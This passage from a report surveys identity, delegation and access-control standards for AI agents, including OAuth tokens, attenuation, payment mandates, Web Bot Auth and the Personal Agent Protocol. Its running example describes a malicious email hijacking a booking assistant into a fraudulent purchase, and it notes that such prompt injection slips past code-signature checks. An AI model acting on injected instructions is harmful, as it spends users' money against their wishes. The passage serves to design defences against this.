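IDs are one part of the "agent infrastructure" that the 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues describes. The paper divides this infrastructure by function.

| Function | Components | What it might mean for the hotel booking |
|---|---|---|
| Attributing actions and information | Identity binding, certification, agent IDs | The hotel confirms that a real customer stands behind the assistant |
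| Shaping interactions | Agent channels, oversight layers, communication protocols, commitment devices | The assistant books through an interface made for agents, and a person can step in |
| Detecting and remedying harm | Incident reporting, rollbacks | The user reports the fraudulent offer and the booking site cancels the reservation |

Identity binding means authenticating a person or company and linking them to an agent or its actions. A hotel dealing with the agent, for example, doesn't have to learn who that person or company is. An intermediary could hold the name and disclose it only under set conditions, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations.

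Certification lets someone vouch for an agent, for example by stating which tools it can use or how it handles sensitive data. Chan and colleagues cite TrustARC, formerly TRUSTe, as a discouraging precedent because it certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with the company's seal were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. If certification is voluntary and the checks are weak, the least trustworthy sites have the most to gain from it.

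The second function includes agent channels, which keep agents' traffic separate from everyone else's. If a malicious prompt began to spread from agent to agent, a booking site could close its agent channel while people continued to book rooms. Commitment devices hold agents to agreements they make with each other.

The functions also depend on one another. A site willing to cancel bookings made by hijacked agents needs a way to confirm the hijacking, and the paper suggests an auditor could certify it. The site also needs to know which instance made the booking.

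An operator who adds an oversight layer or a rollback mechanism benefits at once, even if no one else does the same, but an agent ID has no value until hotels, banks and telephone companies recognise it. They have little reason to do so while few agents carry one. Chan and colleagues expect large platforms to drive the adoption of identity binding, because customers prefer to deal with sellers and workers who have a verified person behind them.

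### Borrowed logins and limited tokens

When an agent logs in with its user's password, the site cannot tell the two apart. If the agent makes a bad booking, the user cannot prove that the agent made it, and a dishonest user can blame the agent for their own booking. NIST points out that finance and health care depend on being able to prove who carried out a transaction.

Many developers instead give an agent an API key, a long string that lets any program that presents it use a service. NIST warns that these keys usually give broad access, last a long time, and often end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

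OAuth, the standard behind buttons such as "connect your calendar", gives the agent a limited token instead. Suppose the hotel assistant needs to read the user's calendar:

1. The assistant sends the user to the calendar provider's own login page with a list of the permissions it wants.
2. The user logs in there and approves or refuses the request. The assistant never sees the password.
3. The provider returns a one-time code, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token.
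4. The assistant attaches the token to each request. The calendar service checks that the token is genuine and unexpired, and that it covers what the assistant wants to do.

Someone who intercepted the code in the third step could try to use it first. A safeguard called PKCE prevents this. The assistant creates a secret at the start, sends the provider only a scrambled version, and must later present the secret itself to redeem the code. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, an OpenID Foundation white paper (lead editor South, 2025), notes that the community around MCP has adopted OAuth 2.1, a revision that makes PKCE mandatory.

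OAuth limits what the agent can do, but the service may still know little about who is using the token. South reports that services often don't distinguish an agent's calls from the user's own in their logs. When the logs do identify the software, they usually contain only a client ID, which identifies the application but not the running copy. MCP has also let applications register for a client ID automatically, without connecting it to any developer or company. This made it easy to link many agents with many tools but left services with large numbers of anonymous clients.

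### Naming both the user and the agent

A delegated token should identify both the user whose authority it carries and the agent using it. OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange provides a way to do this. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published the standard in 2020, before today's agents existed, for software services that call each other.

The assistant sends the authorization server, the program that issues tokens, one token representing the user and another representing itself. The server checks both and issues a new one. The standard allows two results. In impersonation, the new token identifies only the user. In delegation, it identifies the user as the subject and the agent as the actor. For the hotel booking, a delegated token might contain the following:

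```
{
  "iss": "booking-site-login",
  "aud": "booking-site-reservations",
  "sub": "user-4821",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-assistant-4:7f3c" },
  "scope": "rooms.search rooms.book",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "hotel_booking",
      "max_total": "600.00", "currency": "USD" }
  ],
  "exp": 1796482800
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the only service that should accept it. The subject, `sub`, is the user, and the actor, `act`, is the running copy of the assistant. The scope lets the assistant search for and book rooms, but not change the user's password or read past invoices. The expiry time, `exp`, is 15:00 UTC on 5 December 2026, written as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The server signs the whole token, so the assistant can't raise the limit to $900 without invalidating the signature.

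Ordinary scopes are fixed labels that cannot include a price. The spending limit therefore uses an extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which NIST describes as a response to scopes being too coarse. The reservation service has to be able to process the extra field and enforce the limit.

If a thief copies this token, the reservation service will accept it from the thief too. An extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession, or DPoP, ties the token to a private key that stays with the assistant. The assistant signs each request with the key, so the token alone is not enough.

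Suppose the "partner hotel" from the malicious email also rents rooms through this booking site. The fooled assistant can still make the $590 booking, because the token allows it. But the site's log now records that `travel-assistant-4:7f3c` made the booking under authority from user 4821. The user can cite this record in a dispute, and the operator knows which session to examine.

The new fields are useful only if someone reads them. South recommends a gateway in front of a company's services that inspects each token, asks a central policy service for a decision, and logs the user and the agent separately. Many older services accept only a plain API key. The gateway can exchange the detailed token for one, but then only the gateway's log shows that an agent was involved.

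### Delegation credentials

A hotel that has never dealt with a user or their assistant may want to know more than a normal token contains. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would let the hotel verify that the sender is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions.

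Their design builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth that many sites use for "log in with" buttons. The user first logs in to an OpenID provider, which is the company that vouches for the user's identity, and registers the agent there. The agent then carries three tokens:

- The user's ID token is the same kind that people already use to log in. It contains information about the user, and the provider signs it.
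- The agent-ID token describes the agent. It may hold only an identifier, or it may include the fuller attributes that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024.
- The delegation token authorises this agent to act for this user. It contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each of the other two, so nobody can pair it with a different user or agent. It also sets the limits and expiry time, and it can give an address where a service may check whether the user has withdrawn permission.

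The user signs the delegation token. In token exchange, the authorization server signs the record of what the user allowed, so the hotel relies on that server to have recorded it correctly. A user's own signature is stronger evidence, but few people have a signing key or know how to look after one. A phone or digital wallet would probably sign for them, and the signature would then prove only that somebody pressed "approve" on that device.

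A service can also learn about an agent's weaknesses from the credential. In one of the paper's examples, a doctor's AI agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it every record, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it bases its diagnosis on part of the evidence. It adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the credential had stated that the agent could not process video, the portal could have asked a person to review the video.

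Users could also issue separate credentials for separate parts of their lives. An assistant with one credential for work and another for personal errands couldn't use the personal one to open company files.

The World Wide Web Consortium's verifiable credentials can also carry the same information. They don't need a central provider to validate every use, and the holder can reveal some facts and withhold others, as with the online proof of age that Lessig described. OpenID Connect has better-tested tools for renewing and revoking tokens, so South and colleagues expect combinations of the two to be most practical.

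### From plain language to access rules

None of these credentials helps much if the user can't say what the agent may do. South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a list of folders. People naturally describe tasks, but ordinary software can enforce only precise rules, which are much easier to write for resources. A phrase such as "sensitive data" may mean different things to the user, the model and the hotel.

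The paper recommends using resource rules as the foundation and having a language model translate the user's wishes into them. In its example, a user asks to let an agent read and change the folders about "projectAlpha" but not the financial folders. The model lists the project's folders and adds an explicit ban on a folder called "financials2023". The user corrects the list if necessary and approves it. Ordinary code then enforces the rules, even if an attacker fools the agent.

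The translation is the weak point, and South and colleagues leave tests of its reliability to future work. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, even proprietary models often failed to choose the smallest set of permissions. Users should catch some mistakes when they review the result, but they are more likely to notice wrong entries than missing ones. For example, someone who reads a ban on "financials2023" may not remember that the project's budget is in a folder called "planning".

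The translated rules can also leave some decisions for later. If a policy neither allows nor forbids access to a certain folder, the agent would stop and ask the user. For work that continues when the user is away, South points to the Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) protocol, which sends the request to the user's phone. The agent can work on other parts of the job while it waits.

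### Chains of agents

A travel assistant might pass the hotel search to a specialist agent, which passes the payment to a third agent. Each handover needs a new credential, which could grant too much authority. Attenuation is the rule that an agent may pass on all or part of its authority, but no more than it has.

In symbols, let P₀ be the set of actions the user authorised and Pᵢ the set that the i-th agent in the chain may take. Attenuation requires

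Pᵢ₊₁ ⊆ Pᵢ for every handover.

It follows that Pₙ ⊆ P₀, so the last agent can do only what the user authorised, however long the chain is. Likewise, no credential should last longer than the one it came from.

One way to enforce the rule is to send every handover through an authorization server, which compares the new request with the existing token and refuses any request for broader permissions. This works well inside one company, but between companies, every party has to be able to reach the server and trust it.

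The alternative is a token that its holder can restrict without asking anyone. Macaroons, a format that Birgisson and colleagues at Google introduced in 2014, work this way. The issuer has a secret key k and computes a first signature from the token's identifier. Each new restriction produces a new signature from the previous one:

s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier), sᵢ₊₁ = HMAC(sᵢ, restrictionᵢ₊₁).

HMAC is a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The travel assistant can add "search only" and pass on the token with the new signature. The search agent can add further restrictions, but it can't remove that one, because it can't work back to the earlier signature. When the booking site receives the token, it recomputes the signatures from k and checks every restriction.

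The subset rule does not limit total spending. Suppose the assistant may spend $600 and gives each of two sub-agents a credential with a $600 limit. Neither credential exceeds the original, but together the sub-agents can spend $1,200. To prevent this, the assistant has to divide the budget in advance, or some service has to keep a running total.

South lists the lack of clear attenuation mechanisms across such chains among the main unsolved problems. Where no software enforces the rule, even rare mistakes add up. Suppose each handover has a probability p of granting more than it should, and that the handovers are independent. All n of them stay within scope with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one exceeds its scope is

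1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With illustrative values of p, this gives:

| Chance of excess at each handover | 1 handover | 3 handovers | 10 handovers | 20 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 1% | 3.0% | 9.6% | 18.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

Real handovers are probably not independent. If the same model writes every credential, it may make the same mistake each time or not at all, and the chance of at least one error would then be lower than the formula gives. If every handover has the same p, that chance lies between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). With ten handovers at 1% each, the range is 1% to 10%, so the 9.6% calculated by assuming independence is close to the worst case. But if mistakes are correlated, a chain with one excessive grant is likely to have several.

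Attenuation software stops an agent from passing on authority it doesn't have, but the agent can still give all of its authority to a sub-agent that needs only a little. Least privilege therefore still requires somebody to work out what authority each step needs.

Token exchange can record a chain of delegation by placing one `act` field inside another, so the hotel could see that a payment agent received its authority from the travel assistant. But under the standard, a service deciding on access may consider only the current actor in the chain, and the earlier ones are listed for information. NIST mentions a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, that aims to carry the context of an authorization along the whole chain so that authority narrows at each step.

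*Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026), a guest post for the Decentralized Identity Foundation by a veteran advocate of capability-based security, opposes forbidding agents to delegate, which a company might do out of caution. A practical reason to agree is that an agent that can't give a helper a narrower credential may still be able to give it its own. The company would then have a chain of agents with full authority and no record of the handover.

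### Payment mandates

Banks have long treated a person typing a card number or tapping a card as evidence of consent to a payment. When an agent pays, the bank can't tell whether the customer chose the purchase. A payment mandate is a delegation credential for this case, a signed record of what the customer has agreed the agent may buy.

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal. In the protocol's original design, a user who is present for the purchase signs a "cart mandate" that fixes the items and the price. A user who will be away signs an "intent mandate" beforehand, with conditions such as a price limit and an expiry date. A third record shows the card network and the bank that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

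For the hotel booking, the user might sign an intent mandate for "a refundable room near the venue, up to $600". The non-refundable $590 booking would then violate the mandate, and the bank would have signed evidence of this if the user disputed the charge. But the mandate protects the user only if they think to include the right conditions. If they had written only "a hotel, up to $600", the fraudulent booking would satisfy the mandate, and the signed evidence would count against them.

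Visa and Mastercard announced their own programmes for agent payments in 2025. Both replace the card number with a token that an agent can use only in limited ways. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also uses signed requests, which the next section explains, to help shops tell approved agents from other bots.

The FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is working on the step before payment, in which a user proves that an agent is theirs. NIST reported in August 2026 that FIDO's work on authenticators for agents, which would be bound to users' identities, was still in its early phases. In September, *Agents are going rogue* (McConvey, 2026) listed FIDO among several organisations building layers for trust and human approval, along with GLEIF, which oversees a global system of company identifiers. For now, a shop that wants to accept agents has to choose among schemes with different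 owners, and it may not recognise a customer's mandate from a scheme it doesn't use.

### Where the standards stand

Identity technology for agents is most mature where one organisation controls both the agent and the services it uses. South's OpenID paper concludes that existing OAuth tools work well when an employee's AI assistant searches the company's own customer database while the employee waits. The company has one login system and one set of policies, and it can remove the agent's access centrally. The tools start to fail when the agent works for hours unattended, serves several people at once, or crosses into another organisation.

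SPIFFE, a framework for giving programs cryptographic identities, shows why it is hard to identify agents across organizations. It can issue each agent an identity that expires quickly and renews automatically, so there is no permanent key to steal. But it verifies a program by inspecting the infrastructure the program runs on. A hotel can't inspect the servers of a customer's AI provider, so it learns little from an identity issued there. The IETF's WIMSE project (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) is trying to extend such identities across systems.

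South sketches several ways to identify agents more widely. A company can treat an agent as a software service and add details such as the model and its version. It can derive the agent's identity from the user's session, which suits an assistant that acts for only one person. Organisations can agree to recognise each other's identity systems, or each agent can hold its own keys and prove its identity directly. Vendors including Microsoft and Okta already sell identity management for agents, but their systems work together only to a limited extent. If an agent needed a different identity for each vendor's customers, this would bring back the fragmentation that common standards are meant to prevent.

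NIST has started with the easier half of the problem, agents inside enterprises. Booth and colleagues' concept paper of February 2026 proposes a demonstration using OAuth, OpenID Connect, SPIFFE and related standards to produce a practical guide for organisations. It leaves external agents from untrusted sources, such as the unknown assistant that contacts the hotel from the open web, for possible later work.

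NIST received more than 600 formal replies, which suggests strong demand. The figure comes from *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference talk on the agency's next steps. In reply to a separate NIST request for information on securing AI agents, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people and agents expect of identity systems and what organisations have deployed. Users and agents expect fine-grained control from software that is still maturing.

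In a post of August 2026, NIST argued that developers should start with existing standards, because many of the dangers come from old habits such as permanent keys and shared passwords. It was more cautious about consumers, whose agents a business can neither register nor manage. NIST expects people to keep sharing their passwords unless the secure way to connect an agent is also the easy way. A second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), followed in October. In November, the IETF's 127th meeting included sessions on OAuth, WIMSE and AUDIT.

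Some common arrangements have no accepted standard. A team may share one agent in a chat channel where members have different rights to see company files. If the agent uses the access of the team's most senior member, it may reveal a salary file to everyone, but if it uses only the access all members share, it may be unable to do its job. South found no popular protocol for this case. OAuth's limits also don't apply to an agent that operates a website's graphical interface in a browser where the user has already logged in, so the agent can press any button the user can.

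### Withdrawing authority

Suppose the user discovers the malicious email halfway through the booking and wants to stop the assistant. The user can tell the authorization server to revoke the assistant's permission, but the booking site may never contact that server. Many services check only a token's signature and expiry time, because this is fast and works without a connection to the issuer. At such a service, the sample token above would keep working until 15:00.

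A service can check an agent's token with its issuer at every request, which makes revocation almost immediate but adds delay and gives the issuer a record of everything the agent does. The usual compromise is to use tokens that expire quickly. A token that lasts five minutes gives a hijacked agent at most five more minutes at each service. But an agent that works overnight then needs a credential for renewing its tokens, and a thief who steals it can keep getting new tokens until someone cancels that credential too.

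Revoking access is harder in a chain of agents. If the travel assistant has already passed credentials to a search agent and a payment agent, revoking the assistant's token doesn't necessarily revoke theirs. Tokens that holders can restrict offline make this worse, because the issuer may not know the restricted versions exist. If every agent follows the attenuation rule for time, the credentials they pass on expire no later than the original, which limits the damage. But a user who gave the assistant a week to plan a trip could still be exposed for up to a week.

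The operator may also need to retire the agent entirely. South describes a draft extension to SCIM, the standard companies use to create and remove employees' accounts, that would cover agents too. Deleting an agent's identity would then remove its access in every connected system. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) ties an agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model. Services check this link at each critical operation, so an altered agent would lose its access. This would catch tampering with the software, but a prompt injection changes neither the code nor the model, so an agent hijacked that way would still pass the check.

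Official guidance on tokens in general is further along. In September 2026, NIST and the US cybersecurity agency CISA completed recommendations on issuing, verifying and revoking tokens, as Jadhav (2026) reported in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*. The guidance is for government agencies and their cloud providers, which can require suppliers to follow common rules. A traveller whose assistant has passed credentials to agents at three other companies can't require this of those companies, and no standard yet ensures that a single cancellation reaches every agent.

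## Letting websites decide which agents to admit

A hotel can use a delegation credential only if its website has software that accepts one. Many sites offer only web pages made for people, so an assistant booking a room there has to click through the pages in a browser, as a customer would. The hotel then has to decide whether to admit the visitor based on little more than its traffic.

### Agents that use a site like a person

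OAuth's limits don't apply to an agent that uses a site through a browser, because the browser doesn't present a scoped token. After a customer logs in, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a string that the browser attaches to every later request. A request with that cookie usually has the full powers of the account. The customer therefore has no way to let an assistant only look up a reservation. An assistant that uses the customer's browser, or logs in elsewhere with the customer's password, can also cancel the reservation, spend the customer's loyalty points and change the contact details.

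The Personal Agent Protocol, a new standard for dealings between agents and companies, describes access as "all or nothing", because either the company blocks the agent or the agent signs in as the user and can do whatever the user can. A user or operator can restrict the browser from their own side with a tool like ceLLMate, but the company has no way to know that they have.

The problem is more pressing because so many visitors are automated. Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, filters this traffic for site owners. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* reports that, by Cloudflare's count, bots make about 57% of all web requests. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that agents are the fastest-growing part of the automated traffic on the company's network.

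### Why the older signals fail

Many sites publish a file called robots.txt, which lists the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Polite crawlers obey it, but nothing enforces its rules, so abusive ones ignore it. The rules also cover only which pages a program may fetch, so a hotel can't use them to allow a booking but forbid twenty that the customer will later cancel.

Browsers also send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software. Any program can send any string, and an assistant that controls an ordinary copy of Chrome will normally send Chrome's. IP addresses, which show where a request comes from on the network, are harder to fake. But Prosopo (2026), a company that sells bot detection, points out that lists of known addresses go out of date. Many agents also run in large data centres, where a customer's assistant may share an address with a program that copies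 the hotel's prices every minute.

Other checks try to establish that the visitor is human. Gradient's *why web authentication breaks for ai agents*, a post by an investor in browser-agent companies, lists several. CAPTCHAs test eyesight, rate limits are based on human clicking speed, and some systems compare mouse movements with human patterns. Another check flags "impossible travel", when an account logs in from two places too far apart for a person to have travelled in the time between logins. An assistant that runs in the cloud can trigger this check while its user is at home.

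These tests separate people from programs, but a hotel wants to separate customers from abusers. A customer's assistant may fail because it is a program, while a fraudster can pass by using a program that imitates a person or by hiring someone to take the test. As Cloudflare (2026) put it in April, "There are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." The company's newer tool, Precursor, monitors a visitor's whole session instead of checking once at the start. This should help catch a visitor who passes the first test and then copies thousands of pages, but it doesn't show whom a well-behaved assistant is acting for.

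### Web Bot Auth

In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, a way for automated visitors to prove their identity with cryptography. The IETF is now working on the specification. Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce* presents the method as an improvement on classifying agents by user-agent string and IP address. It works as follows:

1. The operator creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed address on its own website.
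2. When an agent requests a page, the operator's software signs selected parts of the request with the private key. It attaches the signature and the address of the public key.
3. The hotel's site, or a company that filters the site's traffic, fetches the public key. It checks that the signature fits the request and has not expired.
4. The site applies its own rule for that operator. It might admit the agent, limit its number of requests, demand a further check or refuse it.

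A signed request from the hotel assistant might look like this, with the key's identifier and the signature shortened:

```
GET /rooms?arrive=2026-12-12
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: "https://travel-assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent");
    created=1796479200;expires=1796479260;
    keyid="k7Qx...";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mF3p...:
```

The signature covers the domain of the hotel's site and the address of the operator, as listed in the brackets after `sig1`. Because it covers the domain, a dishonest hotel that receives this request can't forward it to another hotel and pass itself off as the assistant. The signature expires after 60 seconds. It doesn't cover the arrival date, so the ordinary encrypted connection has to protect the date.

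The main advantage of signed requests over a list of IP addresses is that the operator can move its agents to new servers without telling anyone. A fraudster can copy the operator's name into a request, but can't produce a matching signature without the private key.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves only that someone with the private key signed the request. Prosopo notes that a verified agent can still copy a catalogue faster than the site agreed to, follow a malicious user's instructions, or have its credentials stolen. Prosopo sells the behavioural checks it recommends for these cases, but its point is still correct. If the stranger's email from the earlier example fools the assistant into booking the "partner hotel", the booking request will carry a valid signature.

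Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, similarly argues that a site can use an identity layer to learn who is visiting but not to decide whether to admit them. Cloudflare's post on agentic commerce lists three things merchants want to know about a shopping agent: whether it is an approved agent or a malicious bot, whether it represents a returning customer, and whether that customer gave any instructions that the shop should respect. Web Bot Auth alone helps only with the first. Cloudflare says it is working with Visa and Mastercard on all three.

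Signing also makes an agent easier to refuse. If a hotel blocks every agent that identifies itself, an operator may do better by not signing and letting its agent pass for an ordinary Chrome user. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, which a later section covers, arose partly from an accusation of this kind. Arkose Labs, another seller of bot detection, divides agents into those that identify themselves, those that are malicious, and those that are benign but don't disclose what they are. It puts two widely used personal agents, Meta's Muse and Instinct, in the last group. A site that treats every unsigned program as hostile will therefore turn away some real customers, at least until sites give operators a reason to sign.

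### Verified bots and signed agents

Cloudflare has long kept a directory of verified bots, such as search engine crawlers, that its customers can admit as a group. Lee's *The age of agents*, a Cloudflare post from August 2025, announced a separate class called signed agents. A crawler does one repetitive job for its owner, whereas an agent may book a flight for one person and order food for another.

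To count as a signed agent, software had to be generally directed by end users, run on a platform that signed its requests with Web Bot Auth, and follow Cloudflare's policy. The first four signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out remote browsers on which other companies build agents, so a signature from such a platform may leave both the company that built the agent and the person using it unidentified.

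The classification depended on who directed the software, not how it worked. Cloudflare's remote browser, Browser Rendering, became a signed agent because customers decide where it goes. A tool that scans web addresses ran on the same browser but counted as a verified bot, because a single team at Cloudflare directed its traffic and gave it a distinct signature.

Cloudflare has since changed the scheme. According to its current documentation, *Verified bots*, user-driven agents count as verified bots too, and a label shows how each bot operates. "Direct" means a single operator sends all the requests, and "Intermediary" means many end users can start actions through the same service. To be verified, a bot must identify itself honestly, and it must not abuse its access, for example by ignoring robots.txt or sending requests at an unreasonable rate. Accepted ways to identify a bot include a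 signature, a published list of IP addresses, and a reverse DNS lookup, which checks an address against the name registered for it.

The documentation warns that an intermediary involves "transitive trust". The hotel may trust the travel assistant's operator, but that gives it no reason to trust all of the operator's customers.

### Holding one user responsible

Suppose one customer uses the assistant to test stolen card numbers on the hotel's site. The hotel could block the operator's whole platform, but Cloudflare notes that such a block may also turn away honest users who "just want to order pizza".

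Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (5 November 2026) treats this as part of a larger problem, which is that agents act for millions of people but a server sees only the intermediary. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) describes the argument in detail. Bryan Becker, who wrote the Cloudflare post, lists 14 problems that agents create for sites, such as disputed purchases, abused passwords and articles read without anyone seeing an advertisement, and argues that sites bear the cost of nearly all of them.

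VPNs and other proxies are intermediaries that already hide users from sites. A site that distrusts them can block them and ask the user to switch the service off. Becker argues that this will stop being practical once most traffic comes from agents, which may happen soon, though the post gives no date or figure for current agent traffic. Sites would then have to decide how far to trust an intermediary without direct information about the user. Becker mainly discusses agents that run on remote servers and treats those on a user's own computer separately.

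Becker proposes the Intermediation Principle, which holds that users and sites should keep their business relationship and their respective responsibilities for security when an agent comes between them. A site should be able to "recognize, serve, and hold accountable" a user who comes through an agent as if the user had visited directly. For example, a guest who owes a no-show fee would still owe it if an assistant had made the booking. The agent and its operator should also be identifiable and accountable, because agents can work around the clock and in parallel at a scale no user could match.

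This is easy to accept for debts and fraud, where law and contract already bind the user. It is harder to accept for advertising. A site may depend on visitors seeing its advertisements, but visitors have not usually promised to look at them. *User Agents* (Yasskin and Capadisli, 2026), a note on browsers and other software that acts on the web for a person, holds that such software serves its user first when the user's interests conflict with someone else's. The World Wide Web Consortium's architecture group published the note in October, but the consortium itself has not endorsed it. An agent built on this view would still have to be honest, but it could reasonably skip the advertisements and withhold personal details that the site's operator would like to have.

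Cloudflare's post also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Grading identity can be more practical than demanding a name from everyone. For example, a hotel can show its prices to a stranger, but it needs to know who will pay for a room.

To handle the customer with the stolen cards, Cloudflare offers a Hashed User ID, which lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent without affecting the others. A hash function turns an input, such as an account number, into a string that is hard to turn back into the input. A site that sees the same string each time can block that account without learning the person's name. The site still relies on the operator to control who opens accounts. If anyone can open one in a minute, a blocked user can soon return under a new identifier.

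Cloudflare is also experimenting with the Forwarded header, an existing web standard, to tell sites about the end user. Such methods will spread only if operators and sites agree on them, so the company has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to take the work to standards bodies. Rijo notes that Cloudflare has not named the members. The IETF still has much of this to settle. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, Flanagan (2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme of the IETF's November meeting, and asks what identifying them would mean for the people they act for.

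### One company's list

Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this account. It sells site owners tools to see which agents visit, decide which to admit and charge them for access, so the 14 problems it describes are also reasons to buy its products. One of the controls described in the November post blocks agents only on pages that carry advertisements. The company also rents out remote browsers to people who build agents, and it decides how to classify both its own browser and its competitors'.

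Critics object that Cloudflare, a private company, is coming to decide who may use the web. Agent Community approves of Web Bot Auth as a protocol but describes the programme that turns a signature into a widely trusted "green light" as "centralized and curated". Operators have to apply to Cloudflare for this status. If Cloudflare declines, they have to ask customer support why, because the dashboard doesn't show the reason. Cloudflare can also withdraw the status. Its directory, BotBase, now tracks badly behaved bots as well as good ones, according to Cloudflare's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*.

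Ingram, a journalist, calls Cloudflare "essentially a giant middleman" and asks whether its solution to unwanted bots is worse than the problem. Bright Data's *One Gatekeeper Is Too Many* makes the objection more forcefully, although Bright Data sells web data collection services and loses business when sites block it. Search Engine Journal raises a similar concern about PACT, a proposed privacy protocol for agents. It expects PACT to give Cloudflare more control, even though the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox are helping to develop it.

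Web Bot Auth is an open standard. An operator publishes its key on its own website, and anyone can check the signature without asking Cloudflare. Edge Network's *verified agents* describes a rival service that recognises Web Bot Auth signatures, admits verified agents by default and lets each site set its own policy. Sites that use Cloudflare can also choose which kinds of AI bot to block.

Anyone can verify who signed an agent's request, but a hotel that has never heard of the agent's operator still needs someone to tell it whether that operator behaves well, and most hotels will not investigate for themselves. Browserbase, which stands to gain from wide acceptance, compares the signature to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many places accept it. Even if a new operator signs its requests, sites can still turn its agents away because it isn't on a large provider's list. Competing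 lists would reduce large providers' power to exclude operators, as would published reasons for refusals and a way to appeal.

### A standard entrance for personal agents

Sites could instead tell agents openly what they may do. On 6 October 2026, Sierra, which builds customer-service agents for companies, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy". According to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026), Meta, Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart are also developing it.

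The protocol's website uses a hotel to show the choices it adds between blocking an agent and giving it everything:

| What the agent may do | Condition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The hotel blocks all agents |
| Search for rooms | Open to any agent |
| See reservations | The user has signed in |
| Book a room | The user approves |
| Anything the user can do | The agent acts as the user |

poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, describes a visit under the first draft, published on 9 October. The agent fetches a file called `poppy.json` from a fixed address on the company's site, which lists the ways to connect and sign in. It can then ask general questions as a guest. If the task needs the user's account, the user signs in through OAuth, either on the company's own page or with credentials already set up with the agent, and chooses read-only or write access.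 The company decides whether the agent works through its website, its programming interface or the company's own agent.

Developer software that implements the October draft adds some protections against the failures described earlier. *Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) explains that a company can propose an important action as a numbered version, and the user approves that exact version before the agent confirms it. If the price later changes, the approval should not cover the new terms. Each company also receives a different identifier for the same user, so it can recognise a returning customer without learning who that customer is elsewhere.

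The October draft's basic permissions let the user choose only between read-only and write access, though finer limits are planned. That choice can't limit the assistant to spending up to $600 on one hotel, although a delegated token with the right extension can. Without such a token, the user would have to catch a bad booking at the approval step.

Reported adoption has been quick. PyTorchKR's forum post *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026) reports that by mid-November the specification had reached version 1.0 and had more than 100 design partners. According to Sierra, every Shopify shop now publishes the file automatically, and Muse looks for it first on every site it visits. But when the post's author checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury on 17 November, their files still used version 0.4, which an agent that supports only 1.0 could not use. Signed approvals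 and payments tied to an approval were still listed as future work.

The protocol lets each company decide which agents to admit, so it doesn't help a user whose hotel prefers to block agents. Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, supports an open standard but expects power to concentrate with whoever runs discovery, sets the default permissions and sees the sessions. Most customers will accept the recommended defaults, so those may matter more than the options in the specification. Neely advises companies to ask whether an agent without certification could still reach them, and points out that admission rules don't settle who is liable when an agent makes a mistake.

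## Using interface design to keep people in charge

Most of the controls described so far work out of the user's sight. The user sees a screen with some record of the agent's work and a few buttons. In their 2025 paper on user interfaces, Feng and colleagues argue that regulators should set rules for this screen, because a control on it works only if the underlying software supports it.

Suppose a law required every travel assistant to have a stop button. The operator would have to build an agent that can halt partway through a job and keeps track of what it has already done. The law wouldn't need to describe that engineering. An inspector could also test compliance by pressing the button, without access to the model or its code.

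Feng and colleagues looked for controls worth requiring in 22 agent systems from research papers, product releases and open-source projects, including Claude Code, Cursor, Manus and OpenAI's Operator. To be included, a system had to be publicly available or documented in detail, have a graphical or command-line interface, work in two or more steps, and use tools or execute actions. Three of the researchers divided up the systems, read the papers, watched demonstrations and tried the software where they could. They labelled screenshots of individual screen elements by function, grouped similar ones on a shared board, and discussed the groups each week. Through this method, called visual thematic analysis, they identified six recurring design patterns.

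Feng and colleagues identified what designers have built but did not test whether the designs help users. Many of the patterns make agents easier to use, so developers already have good reason to adopt them. Feng and colleagues still want regulation, because a developer could later remove a control for convenience, under market pressure, or because a trial on live users favoured a version without it.

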